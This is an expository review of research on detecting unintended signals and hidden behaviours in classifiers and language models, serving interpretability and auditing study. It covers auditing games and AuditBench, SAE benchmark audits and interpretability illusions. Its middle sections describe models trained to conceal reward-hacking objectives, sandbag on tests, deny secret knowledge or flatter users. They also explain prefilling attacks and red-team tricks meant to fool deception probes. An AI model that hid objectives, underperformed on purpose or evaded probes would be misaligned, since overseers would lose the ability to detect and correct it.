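Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, set up such a test for image classifiers. They trained networks to sort hand X-rays into five age groups, to grade arthritis in knee X-rays and to recognise ten breeds of dog. In each case they planted one of three signals in the images of a single class: a hospital's text tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared on images of children before puberty.

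To check what a network had learned, they took images without the signal that the network put in some other class, added the signal, and counted how many moved to the planted class:

spurious score = P(answer is "pre-puberty" with the tag | answer was something else without it).

The experimenters called a model "spurious" if its score was above 0.85 and "normal" if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and every class. The check works because they knew about the tag and could make disambiguating data, such as a tagged X-ray of an adult, at will.

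They then tested three kinds of explanation:

- *Feature attribution* produces a heat map of the pixels that most affect the answer.
- *Concept activation* starts from a concept that the user chooses, such as "hospital tag", and a collection of images that show it. A linear probe trained to tell these images from others gives a direction for the concept. The method then measures how much a class's score changes along that direction.
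- *Training-point ranking* orders the training images by how much each one influences the network's loss on a given test image.

Adebayo and colleagues scored the explanations with three measures, each a similarity between two explanations. For the tag they are:

- known-signal detection = similarity of (a spurious model's explanation of a tagged image) to (an ideal explanation that marks only the tag);
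- cause for concern = similarity of (a spurious model's explanation of an untagged image) to (a normal model's explanation of an untagged image);
- false alarm = similarity of (a normal model's explanation of a tagged image) to (a spurious model's explanation of a tagged image).

A good method scores high on the first measure and low on the other two. A high cause-for-concern score means the defective model looks healthy to anyone who has only untagged images. A high false-alarm score means a healthy model looks defective when an image contains a tag.

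### What the explanations revealed

Adebayo and colleagues compared heat maps using a standard index of how alike two images look. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for four attribution methods on hand X-rays.

| Method | Tag: known signal | Tag: cause for concern | Tag: false alarm | Blur: known signal | Blur: cause for concern | Blur: false alarm |
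|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

All four methods marked the tag reasonably well when it was in the picture and the model relied on it, but none marked the blur. Guided Backprop detected the tag best but also gave the most false alarms. Earlier research had found that methods of its type produce much the same map regardless of what the network's later layers have learned, which may explain both results.

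The false alarms are worse than the table suggests. Adebayo and colleagues also compared normal models' maps with the ideal map, which marks only the tag. On the dog pictures, the simplest method's maps were closer to that ideal for normal models (0.76) than for spurious ones (0.71), so a viewer could not have told from a highlighted tag whether the model used it.

The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. By Adebayo and colleagues' own scale, a score of 0.35 to 0.39 is weak similarity, so with three of the methods, the spurious models' heat maps looked different from the normal models' even on images without a tag. They nevertheless conclude that these methods don't reveal an unknown signal. This is reasonable for someone who has only one model and no normal version to compare it with, because even an odd-looking heat map of an untagged hand wouldn't suggest a tag.

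Concept activation detected the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when the experimenters tested for them. It also gave fewer false alarms than the heat maps. But when they tested only clinical concepts, such as the wrist and particular finger joints, the results for spurious and normal models were statistically indistinguishable. Training-point ranking worked for all three signals, but only when the test image contained the signal. The top-ranked training images then contained it too. One standard check on these rankings counts how many of the top images belong to the test image's own class. That share rose in spurious models, so the check misleadingly made them look more trustworthy.

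Each method thus depends on the user to choose a tagged image or propose "hospital tag" as a concept, and she has no reason to do either unless she already suspects the tag. Adebayo and colleagues also tried a method that finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tested, and it didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

An overseer facing the hard version of Marks's problem would be better placed than the cause-for-concern measure assumes, because her ambiguous data would include the tagged X-rays and the heat maps would show her the tag. She would still have to deal with false alarms. If the maps highlight the tag about as often for normal models as for spurious ones, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. If she rejects every model whose map highlights the tag, she will discard good models and may have none left.

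### Two hundred participants

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge classifiers of dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. One of the two groups received a warning about possible unintended signals. Participants saw the model's predictions, either alone or with one kind of explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median answers.

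| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, none of the three explanation methods led people to reject the spurious models. All three lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, and the differences from the control group were statistically significant. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and people who used training-point ranking gave normal models a 3 as well. Only people who had both a warning and concept activation gave the spurious models a median rating below 3. They also rated normal models lower than did people who used concept activation without a warning, so the warning may have made them more suspicious in general.

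Choosing between two named signals is closer to the task with a warning. An overseer who already suspects that her classifier uses either the face or the word HAPPY can test for both, and concept activation gave people some real help with this when the signals were visible. The results without a warning are more relevant to a developer who doesn't know that her data are ambiguous.

### Information that people cannot see

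Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected to the three measures. Heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on known-signal detection and 0.996 on each of the other two, while ideal heat maps scored 1.000, 0.991 and 0.990. The measures barely separate a perfect method from a worthless one without a random baseline. The measures also can't be used to compare heat maps with concept activation, because each kind of explanation needs its own measure of similarity.

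Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human inspector with a classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models on simple pictures of shapes. They trained the classifier to tell the two kinds apart using explanations from 70 models of each, then tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each. The classifier's accuracy is the divergence score. Random guessing would score 0.5, and false alarms lower the score as much as misses do.

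The name comes from information theory. If the classifier is as good as it can be, its loss in bits is

loss ≈ 1 − D(explanations from spurious models, explanations from normal models),

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is 0 if the two sets of explanations have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. In practice the classifiers weren't good enough for this to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues reported accuracy instead.

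| Explanation | dSprites: square | dSprites: stripe | dSprites: noise | 3dshapes: square | 3dshapes: stripe | 3dshapes: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Influential training examples | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Concept extraction | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Every combination did better than guessing. Most surprisingly, the classifier identified spurious models in 3dshapes with at least 98% accuracy from heat maps of pictures that didn't contain the signal or belong to the class it was planted in. A person could not recognise any warning in these heat maps. The differences in the cause-for-concern scores may therefore have been informative after all, though not to a human reader.

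This doesn't solve the problem of the unknown signal. Cardozo and colleagues trained and tested a separate classifier for each signal, using explanations from dozens of models known to rely on the signal it had to detect. This setup is closer to Li and colleagues' study of populations of bracket networks than to the inspection of one unfamiliar model. A harder test would train a classifier on models that rely on squares and stripes, then give it models that rely on noise. The classifiers may also have learned to recognise a general effect of training on altered pictures rather than reliance on the signal. A similar doubt has since arisen about language models.

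### Auditing games with language models

In an *auditing game*, one group trains a language model to have a hidden property and another group tries to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) describe an early example in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They taught a model about the errors of reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training, then trained it to exploit those errors and conceal that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. The three teams that had its weights and training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages, did not find it.

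The successful teams used SAEs, but they also used behavioural attacks and searched the training data. The game is therefore evidence that more access helps, but we can't tell from it how much of the help came from inspecting the model's internals. An overseer who can read the training data may find a planted objective described there, but can't learn from ambiguous data which of two signals a model has learned. The game also included no model without a hidden objective, so a team that always reported one would have been right that it existed.

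Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) added innocent models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, which means they hid their abilities on some tests. The other three were benign, but two of them had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers without training the models, then another 80 with training allowed. The blue team reported its confidence that each model was sandbagging as a percentage.

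| Model | What it was | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | sandbagger that imitates a weaker model on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | sandbagger on computer-security tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | benign, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | benign, sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | benign, a copy of the weaker model padded with layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

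The blue team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. In the first phase it accused all three benign models and wrote that Cedar was the only one fit for use.

The red team had trained Cedar to match the weaker model's output probabilities, and Yew was the weaker model itself. The two behaved almost identically on the tests, though not identically in Marks's strict sense, and they reached their similar answers for very different reasons. The blue team concluded the opposite of the truth about both from transcripts and prompting.

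Internal evidence would have helped here, because the blue team's linear probes for deception correctly pointed to Cedar on many of the tests. But the probes also reacted to double negatives, as the red team had hoped, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. Training eventually exposed Cedar, since a single correct demonstration of a test question restored its full ability. This sometimes improved benign models too, so training was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it.

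The researchers tried SAEs on the models only after they knew the answers. The SAEs showed some promise, but Taylor and colleagues point out that this is not strong evidence that the blue team could have won with them. The researchers also could not estimate error rates, because they had one blue team and ten models in total, counting a practice game.

### Internal and behavioural tools compared

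Games between people are slow, and nobody can play the same game twice. Later benchmarks use a language model as the inspector, so researchers can repeat the investigation with different tools.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. Models in one family gave advice suited to a woman, or to a man, but claimed not to know the user's gender. A smaller language model then tried to guess the secret. The most effective tool was *prefilling*, in which the inspector writes the first words of the model's answer ("My secret is:") and lets the model continue. Prefilling and a related attack, which makes the model write the user's next message, succeeded more than 90% of the time in two of the three families. SAE features and the *logit lens*, which translates a middle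 layer's activations directly into predictions of the next word, also helped, but less than prefilling.

Cywiński and colleagues controlled well for false alarms by extracting the same information from the original models, which had no secret. In two of the families, this information didn't help the inspector or even misled it. In the third, where the secret was an encoded instruction, it helped slightly because the original model could already decode some of the instruction. The improvement therefore came mostly from what the models had learned, not from giving the inspector more text to read. But the inspector knew what kind of secret to look for, and for gender it only had to choose between two answers.

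In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave the inspector a much more open task. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Two of the four learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from documents describing it, and one in each pair was trained more strongly not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses.

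With ordinary conversation alone, the agent named the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a helper model write many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text. Similar tools for prefilling and for writing the user's messages reached 51.6% and 53.2%. Internal tools did worse. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents with the weaker training against confessing, but made almost no difference on the corresponding models trained on conversations. On models with the stronger training, they lowered success by three to four percentage points. SAEs helped little on any type of model.

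SAEs helped more in some cases than the averages suggest. With one type of model that was sceptical of AI regulation, SAE features about governance and regulation raised the agent's successes from 1 run in 16 to 8, though prefilling with a helper model succeeded in 15. In a model that faked solutions to impossible coding tasks, the SAE found features for the format of programming-contest problems, but the agent still failed to guess the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that finding relevant evidence is easier than forming the right hypothesis from it. They expect the way a tool presents its results to matter less as agents become more capable, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is a fairly small model.

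These figures do not show that behavioural tools are also better for choosing between two signals. All 14 behaviours appear in what the models write, and the agent could send any message it liked. An overseer facing the hard version of Marks's problem cannot do that, so the tools that performed best here would have no distinguishing behaviour to examine.

One of the behaviours does come close to her situation. The model gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. None of the internal tools helped to find this. The SAE tool, for example, read the model's activations on 50 general prompts, which are a bit like untagged X-rays because they lack the relevant cue. When the agent instead had other models write the user's messages, some of the imaginary users said that they worked at Anthropic. The agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs with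 one type of model and 14 of 16 with the other. A classifier that only outputs a label can't supply the missing inputs as these models did, but one built on a language model might.

AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms the way the sandbagging game does. Every model has a hidden behaviour, and a run counts as a success if any of the ten guesses is right, so nine wrong guesses carry no penalty. False leads still wasted the agent's effort. One internal tool steers the activations in a direction associated with honesty, and the steered models often reported faults they didn't have. The success rate with that tool fell to 22.3%, well below the rate with ordinary conversation.

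### Planted and natural signals

Planting a signal may leave traces that natural training would not. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 specially trained language models with the models they were made from. They ran both on ordinary web text and averaged the difference in activations over the first few words. This difference revealed the subject of the special training even though the text was unrelated. For a model trained on false facts about baking, for example, it translated into words such as "culinary". Compared with agents that could only talk to the models, an agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the broad aim of the training and over 30 times better at identifying the details.

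Minder and colleagues suspect that the models had overfitted to training data on a single subject. Mixing in unrelated text removed most of the trace, though it sometimes made the models learn the intended property less well. Cywiński and colleagues had the same problem in an earlier version of their experiment, where internal tools were unrealistically effective on one family of models. They corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data. Blind tests on narrowly trained models can therefore overstate how well internal tools work. In AuditBench, these tools helped mainly with models trained on documents about the behaviour, whereas a classifier learns an unintended signal from examples.

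Other features of these tests make them harder than natural cases. Some test models were trained to deny that they use gender, or to favor double negatives in order to confuse a probe, which nobody does to an ordinary classifier. Taylor and colleagues note that their sandbaggers may be harder to detect than models that start sandbagging by accident. However, their rules made the test easier for internal methods in one respect, because the red team could not train its models against those methods.

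For image classifiers, the tag and the stripes are probably easier to detect than most natural signals, because they are conspicuous, sit in one place and predict their class perfectly. The blur more closely resembles natural signals such as an X-ray's exposure or the make of the scanner, and Adebayo and colleagues' methods handled it worst. Their two cut-offs also leave out every model with a spurious score between 0.1 and 0.85. A network trained on natural data may well fall in that range, relying partly on the bones and partly on the scanner, and these tests don't show whether an inspector would notice.

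## Testing whether the extracted features are the right units

People judging X-ray classifiers could see a hospital tag in a heat map, but they couldn't see the blur because no region of the image corresponded to it. SAE features can fail in a similar way. A person can keep or remove only what the dictionary has separated, so she can't remove an unintended signal if no feature corresponds to it.

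### How a faulty dictionary spoils a correct judgement

Suppose a classifier of biographies computes the score

z = p + 2g

and answers "nurse" if z is positive and "professor" if it is negative. Here p is 1 if the biography describes a nurse's work and −1 if it describes a professor's, and g is 1 for a woman and −1 for a man. In the ambiguous data p and g are always equal, so every answer is right. A male nurse gets 1 − 2 = −1, and the classifier calls him a professor. The right edit removes 2g and leaves p.

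The table shows what happens with five dictionaries when the person recognises gender features correctly.

| Dictionary | What she removes | Score that remains | Female nurse | Male nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sound: separate features for work and gender | the gender feature | p | 1 | 1 |
| gender missing | nothing | p + 2g | 3 | −1 |
| work and gender mixed in one feature | the mixed feature | 0 | 0 | 0 |
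| gender split into pronouns (0.8g), first names (0.7g) and relatives (0.5g) | pronouns only | p + 1.2g | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| gender only partly extracted (0.8g) | the gender feature | p + 1.2g | 2.2 | −0.2 |

A signal that is missing from the dictionary is still in the reconstruction error e = a − â, the difference between the real activations and the SAE's reconstruction of them. SHIFT leaves this error in place. The case in the last row is the most misleading, because the person has removed every gender feature in the dictionary and anything else she inspects will look harmless.

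With the mixed feature, both of her options give bad results, since keeping it leaves the male nurse's score at −1. Splitting is easier to repair, because if she also removes the feature for first names, the score rises to 0.5 and the answer is right. But she has to find enough of the pieces, and some may fall below the threshold for her list because each has a smaller effect than the whole.

On ambiguous data alone she sees only the female nurse, whose score is positive for every dictionary except the mixed one.

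These faults occur in practice. Muhamed and colleagues' reduced dictionary lacked gender features, and the neurons in the neuron skyline mixed gender with profession.

### Turning SHIFT into a score

If SHIFT works only with a good dictionary, its success can serve as a measure of the dictionary. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, automated the procedure for this purpose and called the result *Spurious Correlation Removal* (SCR). As in SHIFT, they train a probe on ambiguous biographies, ablate some SAE features and test it on a balanced set. The score is

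SCR = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base),

where A_base is the accuracy before ablation, A_abl the accuracy after it, and A_oracle the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the intended signal. A score of 1 means that ablation recovered all the lost accuracy. The original SHIFT experiment, before any retraining, would have scored (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86 on Pythia and 0.30 on Gemma.

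A program has to choose the features. It ranks them by *attribution* to a probe for some concept c:

I = (v · P) × (average activation with c − average activation without c).

Here v is the feature's direction and P is the probe's weights. The first factor is how strongly the direction changes the probe's output, and the second is how much more active the feature is when the concept is present. A feature that is equally active with and without the concept scores zero, even if its direction strongly affects the probe.

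Karvonen and colleagues used this ranking in two ways. In the version closer to SHIFT, they ranked features by attribution to the biased probe. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then read the five passages that most activated each feature and the five words the feature most promoted, and rated how closely the feature related to each concept. The program ablated the features Claude rated as unrelated to the profession. Claude's ratings agreed moderately with manual labels, with a Cohen's κ of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and Claude tended to miss real connections.

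The other version trains a second probe to predict gender, instead of using a judge, and ablates the features with the highest attribution to that probe. This takes seconds, but it needs gender labels, which SHIFT does not. It is the same method as the feature skyline of Marks and colleagues. It became the standard version, so a high SCR score is not evidence that a person could have identified the signal by reading the features.

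SCR also requires data in which two labels can be made to coincide. Its companion, *Targeted Probe Perturbation* (TPP), works on any set of texts sorted into several classes, such as the biographies of dentists, architects and filmmakers. It trains one probe per class, ablates the features most important to class i, and records how far the accuracy of each probe j falls:

TPP = average fall when i = j − average fall when i ≠ j.

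If removing the "dentist" features lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 25 points and the other probes' accuracy by 3 points on average, the dentist class contributes 0.22. (Karvonen and colleagues print the differences with the opposite sign, which would give a good dictionary a negative score.) TPP tests for mixing, because removing a feature shared by dentists and architects lowers the accuracy of both probes. TPP also uses labels to select features.

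### Larger dictionaries and split features

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, tested more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight measures, including both of these scores. They found that SAEs that copy activations more accurately do not reliably separate concepts better. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn several nested dictionaries from coarse to fine, copied activations slightly less accurately than the best designs but did best on SCR for Gemma-2-2B. This advantage did not appear on the much smaller Pythia-160M.

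For most designs, SCR got worse as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 features to 65,000. Ablating more than 20 features mostly gave the same pattern, so the decline probably isn't just because removing 20 features matters less in a larger dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that large dictionaries split one concept into many narrow features. This is a problem for SHIFT because using a larger dictionary is also the obvious way to capture missing features.

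A related fault is *absorption*. If one concept implies another, an SAE can use fewer active features by learning the narrow concept and a version of the broad one that excludes it. In the benchmark's example, a feature for words that start with S is active on 95% of them, and narrower features replace it on an arbitrary 5%. The word "née" always refers to a woman, so an SAE might similarly learn a feature for "née" and a feature for women that is inactive on that word. Removing only the feature for women would then leave some of the gender signal behind, even though the feature's name and the passages that activate it look right.

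The benchmark also gave an early reason to doubt TPP, because SAEs trained on a randomly initialised copy of Pythia-1B scored higher on it than SAEs trained on the finished model. Karvonen and colleagues warn against comparing the two scores, since probes on the random model start from a lower accuracy. The SAEs for the trained model did much better on SCR.

### An audit of both scores

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) runs three tests on SCR and TPP and recommends against using either. Chanin had also worked on SAEBench.

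Chanin measured the noise in SAE evaluation by scoring one public SAE for Gemma-2-2B five times, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs scored once each must differ by about 3.93s for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level.

Another test tracks an SAE's score during training, because a useful score should rise, or at least not fall, as the SAE learns. Chanin trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored 28 snapshots of each.

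The last test uses artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions, so the true quality of an SAE can be computed. Chanin paired each SAE direction with a different true direction and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs, which is 1 for a perfect match. Chanin then checked, across 35 SAEs, whether those with higher averages also get higher benchmark scores.

The table gives the results for different numbers of ablated features. Chanin treats ten as the standard setting.

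| Score, features ablated | Average over five seeds | Smallest reliable difference | SAEs whose score fell with training | Rank correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR, 10 | 0.174 | 0.031 | 2 of 4 | +0.65 |
| SCR, 100 | 0.364 | 0.063 | 4 of 4 | −0.15 |
| SCR, 500 | 0.351 | 0.086 | 4 of 4 | −0.64 |
| TPP, 10 | 0.025 | 0.039 | 0 of 4 | −0.03 |
| TPP, 100 | 0.157 | 0.086 | 4 of 4 | +0.46 |
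| TPP, 500 | 0.345 | 0.039 | 4 of 4 | +0.60 |

No setting of TPP passes all three tests. With ten features, the smallest difference it can reliably detect is larger than the score, and the score is unrelated to true quality. With more features, the score tracks quality better but falls during training.

The evidence against SCR at its standard setting is more mixed. A correlation of +0.65 is respectable, and the noise is tolerable when the SAEs differ a lot. But two of the four SAEs scored worse with more training, and a perfect dictionary, made of 4,096 of the true directions with exactly the right activations, ranked below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. On three variants of the artificial data, the correlation ranged from +0.90 to −0.10, though this range probably exaggerates how unstable the score is, because each correlation was computed from only five trained SAEs.

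Chanin also trained four closely related Matryoshka SAEs with three seeds each to imitate the small comparisons that researchers usually make. On SCR with ten features, a different one scored highest for each seed.

The failures with 500 features are less damaging than they look, because Karvonen and colleagues had already reported in *SAEBench* that the ranking of designs breaks down at that number, and they based their main results on 20 features. But the correlation was already −0.31 with 50 features, and they considered the ranking stable at that number.

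Chanin's claim that the falling scores imply an untrained SAE is better than a trained one goes too far, because the analysis leaves out the untrained snapshots and measures the trend only after the first 100 million tokens. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that SCR reached about 85% of its final value in the first 20 million tokens of a shorter run. The two results are compatible if the score rises quickly and then gradually falls.

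Chanin's results with two deliberately broken SAEs support this reading. One had random weights. The other had a normal SAE's activations, but each was paired with the wrong direction. On a reduced version of the benchmark, the normal SAE scored 0.208 on SCR and both broken ones scored about zero. SCR can evidently distinguish a working dictionary from a useless one, but it can't reliably rank two that work.

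The SAE with the shuffled directions also shows a weakness of naming features from passages. It scored 0.790, the same as the normal SAE, on the standard test of interpretability, in which one language model describes a feature and another uses the description to predict where the feature is active. The descriptions depend only on where a feature is active, but ablation removes its direction. A person relying on passages alone could therefore name a feature correctly but remove something else when ablating it. In SHIFT, the person also sees which words the direction promotes, which would probably have alerted them to the mismatch.

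### What the audit means for SHIFT

Chanin notes that the tests used the scores as SAEBench configures them. SCR removes a fixed number of features from one SAE, while a person using SHIFT inspects features from many places in the network and removes as many as she thinks necessary. This difference probably matters. In a perfect dictionary, one or two features would carry the unintended signal, so a program that must remove ten would also remove at least eight others. The better the dictionary, the more likely those others are to be clean features that the classifier needs. This would explain why better SAEs scored worse when the program removed hundreds of features.

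The accuracy that Marks and colleagues measured after their edits doesn't depend on whether SCR ranks SAEs well, so the audit doesn't overturn that result either. It does weaken the case for picking the SAE with the best SCR score and assuming that its features are the best ones to read. *Aligned Training* claims to improve on standard SAEs, based on a benchmark adapted from SHIFT, and this claim deserves similar caution unless the gains are well above the noise.

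### Comparison with random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked the more basic question of whether SAEs find a model's features at all. They generated activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 random directions, about 20 of them active at a time, and trained SAEs with exactly 3,200 features. They made some directions much more common than others, as in real models. All four SAE designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common.

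When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other designs still found almost none. BatchTopK, for example, learned features close to only 3 of the 3,200 directions. An SAE can evidently reconstruct activations well without recovering the units that generated them.

The bias towards common directions is the most worrying part for an overseer, because an unintended signal such as a hospital's tag could be rare in the SAE's training data. Gender is a much safer case because pronouns are very common.

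The percentages may not carry over to language models. The artificial features are independent, which makes the task easier than a real one, but crowding 3,200 directions into 100 dimensions makes it harder. Random directions there overlap about five times as much as in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B. In Chanin's artificial data, the average similarity between SAE directions and their true partners was between 0.56 and 0.79, which is better but still far from perfect.

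Nobody knows the true directions in a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three versions whose training was restricted. The first fixes the directions at random values. The second lets the directions change but keeps each one's cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or higher. The third randomizes the encoder, which determines where each feature is active, and learns only its thresholds. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

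| Version | Variance explained | Detecting a concept with one feature | Editing one fact without others |
|---|---|---|---|
| fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| directions kept near a random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| directions fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The last column comes from a test in which the experimenter alters features so that the model says Paris is in Japan but still says that people there speak French. On the interpretability test, the version whose directions stayed near their random starting values scored 0.88, and the fully trained version scored 0.90. Its features had plausible descriptions such as "words expressing kindness".

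Korznikov and colleagues' claim that these baselines match fully trained SAEs is true only if one picks the best baseline separately for each measure. By their own significance tests, the fully trained SAEs do better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 on detecting concepts and 20 of 30 on editing. Training helps, though by less than most people would have expected.

The strongest baseline is also less random than it sounds, because its encoder is free to learn and its directions can move partway toward real features. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of up to 0.6 to a real feature at right angles to that point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Requiring a similarity of 0.95 limits that overlap to about 0.31. The editing score then fell only to 0.681, which is harder to explain by partial learning.

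A clear description is weak evidence that a feature is one of the model's own units, because such a description is nearly as likely when the directions are close to random. Korznikov and colleagues did not run SCR or SHIFT on their baselines, so we don't know whether a person could use directions like these to remove gender from a classifier. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

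### Dictionaries from different seeds

If an SAE recovers a model's own units, a second SAE trained on the same activations with a different random seed should find the same ones. Chanin cites a result by Paulo and Belrose that such SAEs share only about 30% of their features.

*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares this agreement with the agreement between unrelated random dictionaries. After short training, the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations seemed to have stopped improving, but the similarity between directions from different seeds was still within 1.5% of the random level. Longer training brought the directions closer together. Agreement about where the features were active and what effects they had improved more slowly.

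So some of the disagreement comes from stopping training too early, as a developer who watches only the reconstruction error will do. But training longer does not fully solve the problem, because SCR scores for some SAEs fell as training continued.

Disagreement between SAEs matters less for choosing between two signals than for explaining the whole model. One SAE may have a single feature for "she" and "her" and another may have a feature for each, but a person reading either would conclude that the classifier relies on gender. The disagreement is a problem when a signal appears as a recognisable feature in an SAE trained with one seed but is missing or mixed with other signals in an SAE trained with another, because the conclusion would then depend on which SAE the person used.

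### Directions that activate a dormant pathway

The model may not be using a signal even if a direction tracks it perfectly and changing the activations along that direction changes the answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this happens with *subspace patching*, an interchange intervention that copies only the part of the activations along a chosen direction.

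Take a happy/sad classifier with three internal units. Let s be 1 for a smiling face and −1 otherwise, and let w be 1 for the word HAPPY and −1 for SAD. The units and the output are

h₁ = s, h₂ = 0, h₃ = w, and y = 2h₂ + h₃.

The classifier uses only the word. It represents the face in h₁, but h₁ doesn't affect the output. h₂ would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is always zero, so the pathway through it is dormant.

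The direction (1, 1, 0) combines h₁ and h₂. The activation along it depends only on the face, even on crossed images, so the overseer correctly names it "smile". She takes a smiling image marked HAPPY, whose units are (1, 0, 1), and replaces its value along this direction with the value from an unsmiling image marked SAD. The units become (0, −1, 1), and the output changes from 1 to 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1. The answer flips to "sad", and she concludes that the classifier uses the face.

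The patch worked by pushing h₂ to a value it never takes in normal use. Setting the activation's component along the direction to zero would also mislead her, because it gives (0.5, −0.5, 1) and an output of 0. She could expose the mistake by dropping the part of the direction that doesn't affect the output. This leaves only h₂, which is zero for both images, so patching it changes nothing.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued in a reply to Makelov and colleagues that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers some explanations that most researchers would accept. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. They don't dispute that illusions are possible, which the arithmetic above shows, but they disagree with Makelov and colleagues about how often illusions occur and whether a direction that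 fails the test must be wrong.

The risk is greatest when an algorithm searches for directions that change the answer, because it will find a dormant pathway if one helps. An ordinary SAE learns directions that copy the activations it is trained on, and (1, 1, 0) copies them badly because h₂ is always zero. SAEs should therefore be less prone to the illusion. They may still be affected, since directions close to their random initialization will usually also point slightly into dormant dimensions, and in experiments by Korznikov and colleagues such directions were as good for editing facts as fully trained ones.

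## Experiments where the two concepts lie close together

Many of the biography classifier's features are recognisably about gender to anyone who reads them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of making a similar choice when one of the rival concepts is truth. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu introduced it in a 2021 report for ARC. They assume that the model knows things its overseers can't check and that its output may be misleading. An ELK method looks for a pattern in the activations that follows the truth even when the output doesn't. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) identifies generalisation as the main difficulty, because the pattern must stay reliable on questions whose answers nobody can verify. All the labels come from questions that people can answer, and on those questions the truth agrees with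 what a capable person would believe, so the labelled data fit both concepts.

Because of the regress objection, Marks expects SHIFT to fail on this pair when the person names the features. He is more hopeful about *measurement tampering*, where the unintended concept is what the sensors will show. As with the vault cameras, a classifier's constant dependence on the sensors could reveal that it uses this concept. He thinks solving this case would be almost as useful as solving ELK in general.

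Nobody appears to have published a test of SHIFT on either pair. The closest experiments train probes for truth, deception or tampering. A probe is itself a classifier, so if its training data are ambiguous, it can learn either concept.

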